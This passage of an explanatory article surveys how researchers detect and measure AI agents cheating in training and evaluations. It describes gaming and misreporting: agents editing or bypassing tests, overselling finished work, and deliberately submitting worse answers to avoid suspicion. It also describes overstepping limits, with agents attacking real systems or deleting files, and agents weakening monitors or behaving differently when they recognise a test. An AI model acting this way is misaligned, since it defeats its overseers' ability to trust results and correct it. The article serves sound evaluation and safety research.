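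Other causes contributed. Agents that spent more effort reasoning tried riskier strategies, and the most active ones had very large budgets. Agents also influenced one another. One recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part. In a later test, adding the safeguards used in the public version of ChatGPT, which consist of surrounding instructions and software, reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

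Anthropic reached a less definite result about four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic found that some of them, above all Claude Mythos 5, interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. It looked for the origin of this bias in training but could not identify a single root cause. The bias did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training environments did not directly reward it. The search covered only this bias, so it does not rule out that rewarded cheating contributed to the models' recklessness.

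Gamed training therefore probably contributed to the OpenAI incident, but nobody has measured how much. To address both the cheating and the impossible tasks, OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Developers can't find every flaw in their training environments, so they also want to limit what a model learns from exploiting the flaws they miss. Inoculation prompting does this by changing the training instructions. If a coding exercise has a flawed test, developers tell the model in the prompt that exploiting the test is acceptable, and they remove that statement after training.

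Giving a model permission to exploit a test during training invites behaviour that developers want to avoid, but the aim is to keep that behaviour from leading to something worse. The proposed explanation is that a model that exploits a test against the user's wishes has to become more willing to deceive or disobey, and that this willingness can spread to other tasks. If the model has permission, it is only following instructions, so training is less likely to change its general character.

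The concern about character comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task leads it to behave badly in many other areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user that the code was insecure. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

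Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training. Dubiński and colleagues tested it along with two other remedies: mixing bad training examples with harmless ones, and training on harmless examples afterwards. All three worked on the standard questions, but the misconduct returned when a prompt resembled the training.

| Remedy | Bad training examples | What brought the misconduct back |
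|---|---|---|
| Mixing in harmless examples | Recipes for poisonous fish dishes | Questions about fishing or the sea |
| Harmless training afterwards | Insecure code | A request to format the answer as a piece of Python code |
| Inoculation prompting | Insecure code, obvious lies or a Hitler persona | The inoculation prompt, or another prompt of similar form |

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures in which up to 90 percent of the examples were insecure code. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, so a developer who ran only those questions would have declared the models safe. But when the prompt asked for answers in a code template, the rate rose to 22.3 percent with a mixture of just 20 percent insecure code. Training on ten thousand harmless examples after the insecure code did not remove the effect.

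After inoculation, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger the misconduct, even if they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The model had apparently associated its bad behaviour more with the form of the instruction than with the permission it gave. If a company inoculates a model by telling it that cheating is allowed, later telling it that cheating is forbidden might therefore provoke cheating.

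In these experiments, the models imitated fixed examples, whereas Anthropic applied the method in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and usually writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tried to approximate those conditions. Training on examples the model had written itself generally reduced the hidden misconduct, as did including written reasoning, but neither eliminated it. They still consider the three remedies potentially useful because all of them also lowered the rate of misconduct when a trigger was present.

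*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) later found the same weakness in a variant of the method that marks unsafe training situations with a specially learned word. Every tested prompt containing the word made the model behave worse. Negated prompts and prompts that replaced the word with an English synonym often still brought out the misconduct, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

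Developers can't test every prompt that might act as a trigger, but they may be able to predict which ones are risky. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity just before it answered different prompts. The more closely that activity matched what the inoculation prompt produced, the more of the suppressed behaviour came back. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did, so a developer could use it to choose which prompts to test first.

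## Checking whether the outcome is the intended one

Checking an outcome for gaming requires deciding what counts as gaming, which can be hard even in a simple case. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess against a top chess program. Astra was told that the test was of "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The computer also had Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. Astra used Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned it in its final answer.

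Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. In a second version, the instructions linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short file that defined it as doing a task with one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five. Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings and tested the five most promising ten times each. Asking about the model's "own reasoning" instead of its ability cut engine use to one game in ten.

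These few runs are enough to show that the wording mattered. If the definition had made no difference, the chance that the five games without the engine would be exactly the five with the definition would be 1 in 53,130. But five games give only a rough idea of how often Astra would still use the engine after reading the definition. A model that used it 45 percent of the time would avoid it in all five games about one time in 20. The experiment also covers only one model and one type of game.

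Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish a model that fails to infer an unstated rule from one that knowingly breaks a rule. A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that Hoang could try dozens of phrasings to see which one worked, but people who use AI for real work need to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. Both points hold. All 20 games count as specification gaming, because the tester wanted to know how well Astra itself plays. Whether Astra was dishonest depends on how it understood the instructions, which cannot be determined from its moves. The remedy also depends on this, because clearer instructions help with a misunderstanding but may do little about a model that knows the rule and ignores it.

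Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their conduct after cybersecurity tests, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The institute defines cheating as taking any shortcut that goes outside a task's scope or that the rules ban, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 11.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

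### Comparing the score with a second measure

The most direct check is to score the system on a held-out measure that was never used in training and that the system cannot see. The table shows hypothetical scores for a coding model at several points in training.

| Training step | Tests used in training | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| 100 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
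| 200 | 66% | 58% | 8 points |
| 300 | 78% | 57% | 21 points |
| 400 | 91% | 45% | 46 points |

The gap at the start means little, because the held-out tests may be harder. Both scores rise until step 200, so the model is getting better at programming. After that, only the training score rises. A developer who looked only at that score would choose the model from step 400, although the one from step 200 writes better code.

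Small changes in a held-out score can be noise. With 200 held-out problems, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the drop from 58 to 57 percent is meaningless, while the drop to 45 percent is probably real. The score also becomes less reliable when developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions. If 20 versions are equally good and their scores vary independently with that standard error, the best score will be about 6.5 points too high on average. Developers therefore need a fresh set of problems for the final judgement.

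A poor held-out score also doesn't show what went wrong, since a real solution with a bug can fail the same tests as a program that only looks up expected answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily write in the expected answers or edit the test files, and checked several ways of detecting this against human review. Using a language model to judge the solutions was highly effective in clear cases. Adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally, perhaps because an ordinary bug can also make a solution fail them.

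Auditing how a model reached each answer can also serve as the second measure. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. Under the basic instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Adding warnings to the instructions cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure. An audit limited to web searches would therefore have overstated the improvement.

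### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Audits are slow, and a judge can miss things. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the need for a judge by giving agents tests that contradict the task, so they can pass only by cheating. It modifies tests from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in a single test, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version adds a test that requires a different result for an input already tested.

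A language model wrote these changes. For SWE-bench, the researchers kept a task only if both the known correct repair and the unrepaired code failed the new tests. Agents could read and edit the test files, although they were told not to edit them. They could submit up to ten times.

The main experiments used strict instructions, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. GPT-5 still cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others got around them, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to anything or by counting calls to a function so that the same input could produce two different answers.

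The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the short problems. With the loosest instructions, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85 percent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The strict instructions reduced this to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. The loosest version told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. That contradiction doesn't appear to explain the cheating, because the rate stayed above 85 percent when Zhong and colleagues removed the demand to pass the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66 to 54 percent.

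Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human worked better there for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but made agents worse at the ordinary tasks.

Because every pass on the benchmark is a known cheat, it can also be used to measure how many cheats other detectors miss. Language models that monitored the agents caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. A study that relied on such a monitor for complex work could report about half the true rate of cheating.

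Impossible tasks test only what a model does when honest work can't succeed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) also covers ordinary tasks by planting exploits in an existing set of terminal and coding tasks. A program can detect when an agent uses a planted exploit, but not when it uses any other exploit.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes its grader wants in order to tell the two apart.

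Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI system had responded, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate.

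Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. They could keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The measure is

gap = promises broken when the grader wants completion − promises broken when the grader wants honesty

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows OpenAI's leaders, because the two always have opposite preferences. It is near zero if neither preference affects the model's behavior.

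The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time in one world and 24 percent in the other, a gap of 16 percentage points. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time in the first world and 9 percent in the second, a gap of 78 points. The late version also broke most of its promises before it had seen any documents. It largely stopped once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished.

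The documents need to describe the grader and the leaders as wanting opposite things. In early trials with documents about only one party's wishes, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour could have meant that the model was trying to please any of them.

Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over four versions from the same training run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between other parties, such as users and leaders, changed much less. They separately tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

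The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. A gap near zero would be hard to interpret, because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. The method also requires training the model further, so outside evaluators can't use it on a system they can only query.

### Evidence from real use

Laboratory tests do not show how often agents mislead people in everyday work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied about 8,600 real coding sessions for the AI research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. A language model checked each session for overselling, where the agent presented its work as more complete or certain than it was, and for monitor evasion, where the agent weakened monitoring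 or review without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test it could not convert, then reported that the integration tests were converted.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as pushing unreviewed code into a live product. A company that ran 1,000 sessions a day would have about 19 severe cases of monitor evasion a day at the SWE-chat rate and almost none at Transluce's rate, so no single figure describes real use. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each one worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A model with a high rate may just have had harder work.

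The judge was told to take particular care to avoid false accusations in severe cases, which makes missed cases more likely. It also read only the record of the session, so it could miss a false claim that nothing in the record contradicted.

Public complaints cover more kinds of work but are harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, gathered from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports, and the project warns that nobody has verified the events they describe. 217 reports are labeled as reward hacking, 45 as test tampering and 622 as destructive actions, and one report can have several labels.

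Researchers cannot calculate a rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or went wrong without a complaint. The numbers can also make a rarer problem look more common, because a user notices deleted files at once but may never notice a weakened test. If users reported one in 100 destructive actions and one in 10,000 tampered tests, the 622 and 45 reports would represent 62,200 destructive actions and 450,000 tampered tests. The collection is more useful for finding kinds of misbehaviour that researchers should test for.

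### What a low cheating rate establishes

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the spread between models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
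| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The definition is broad enough to include both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it or crosses a boundary. It covers cases that some people would call carelessness rather than cheating, such as a scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

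The difference between the highest and lowest cheating rates in the table is far too large to be chance, so cheating at the highest rates is avoidable in current models. Smaller differences are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to that of either GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon.

Even a perfect record leaves room for cheating. If a model cheats with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no cheating in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a clean record is still reasonably compatible with:

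p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Runs, none with cheating | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model with no observed cheating in 50 runs could therefore still cheat about 60 times in 1,000 uses. For an agent that runs millions of times, even the rate in the last row could mean thousands of cases.

The formula assumes that the test runs resemble the work the model will do, and repeating the same scenario does not make them more representative. Suppose a model always cheats in a tenth of all kinds of situations and never in the rest. If 25 scenarios are chosen at random, there is about a 7 percent chance that they include none of those situations, however often each scenario is repeated. An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios has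 the same average cheating rate as a model that cheats 4 percent of the time in every scenario.

A low rate on Gray Swan's tests is good evidence about the scenarios tested but weaker evidence about others, such as harder tasks, where Thaman's models all cheated more. In Hoang's chess experiment, an earlier Astra model than the one at the top of Gray Swan's table used the engine every time the instructions were vague. This shows how much the result in one scenario can differ from an average over others.

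### When a model recognises the test

All these estimates become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and never cheats in those, but cheats in 20 percent of the others. Its measured cheating rate would be 2 percent, but its rate in ordinary use, where it has no reason to suspect a test, would be 20 percent. Running more of the same tests would narrow the margin of error around 2 percent without correcting the estimate.

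When a model detects that it is being tested, the measured rate of misbehavior can also rise. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus behaved normally when no grader was apparent, so it would look worse in tests with an obvious grader than in ordinary conversation.

Keeping the held-out tests secret does not prevent this, because a model can recognise an evaluation without knowing its contents. A model can also lower its score to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The gap between its score and a held-out score would therefore have been smaller than the cheating could have produced.

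A model can recognize some impossible tasks as traps, such as when a test requires two different answers for the same input. It might flag that contradiction and still exploit a less obvious flaw in real work.

Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences into training documents partly because models saw through the simpler approach of stating them in the prompt. One model said it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it looked loyal to users while trying to please the grader. The researchers are unsure whether their method will keep working, because more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

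Reading a model's reasoning helps only when the model writes down what it is responding to. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of records but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training runs, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

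Records of real work largely avoid the problem, which is one reason Transluce used them, but real tasks rarely have a known correct answer to check against. Combining the records with controlled tests helps, because a model that does well in tests and badly in real sessions may be recognising the tests, or the real work may be harder.

### Rules for reporting results

Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks that found only 16 percent of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They want evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, record the exact version of what they tested, and state the conditions, the scoring procedure and the denominator of each rate.

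The number of attempts matters because rare behaviour becomes likely over many tries. A model that cheats in 2 percent of runs has a 64 percent chance of cheating at least once in 50 runs. One evaluator could report that the model usually behaves well and another that it cheated, and both would be right. Fixing the number of attempts beforehand also prevents evaluators from stopping when they like the result.

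The choice of denominator can change a figure just as much. In Kouremetis's basic condition, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, but cheated passes were only 15.4 percent of all attempts. Readers can use the first figure to judge how far to trust a pass and the second to see how much cheating raised the overall score.

The report should also include the exact instructions, given how much a few words changed the results for chess and for impossible coding tasks. However, developers can train on anything that is published. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a scenario was ambiguous. Efroni released all the environments and records of the agents' work, so others can check each case.
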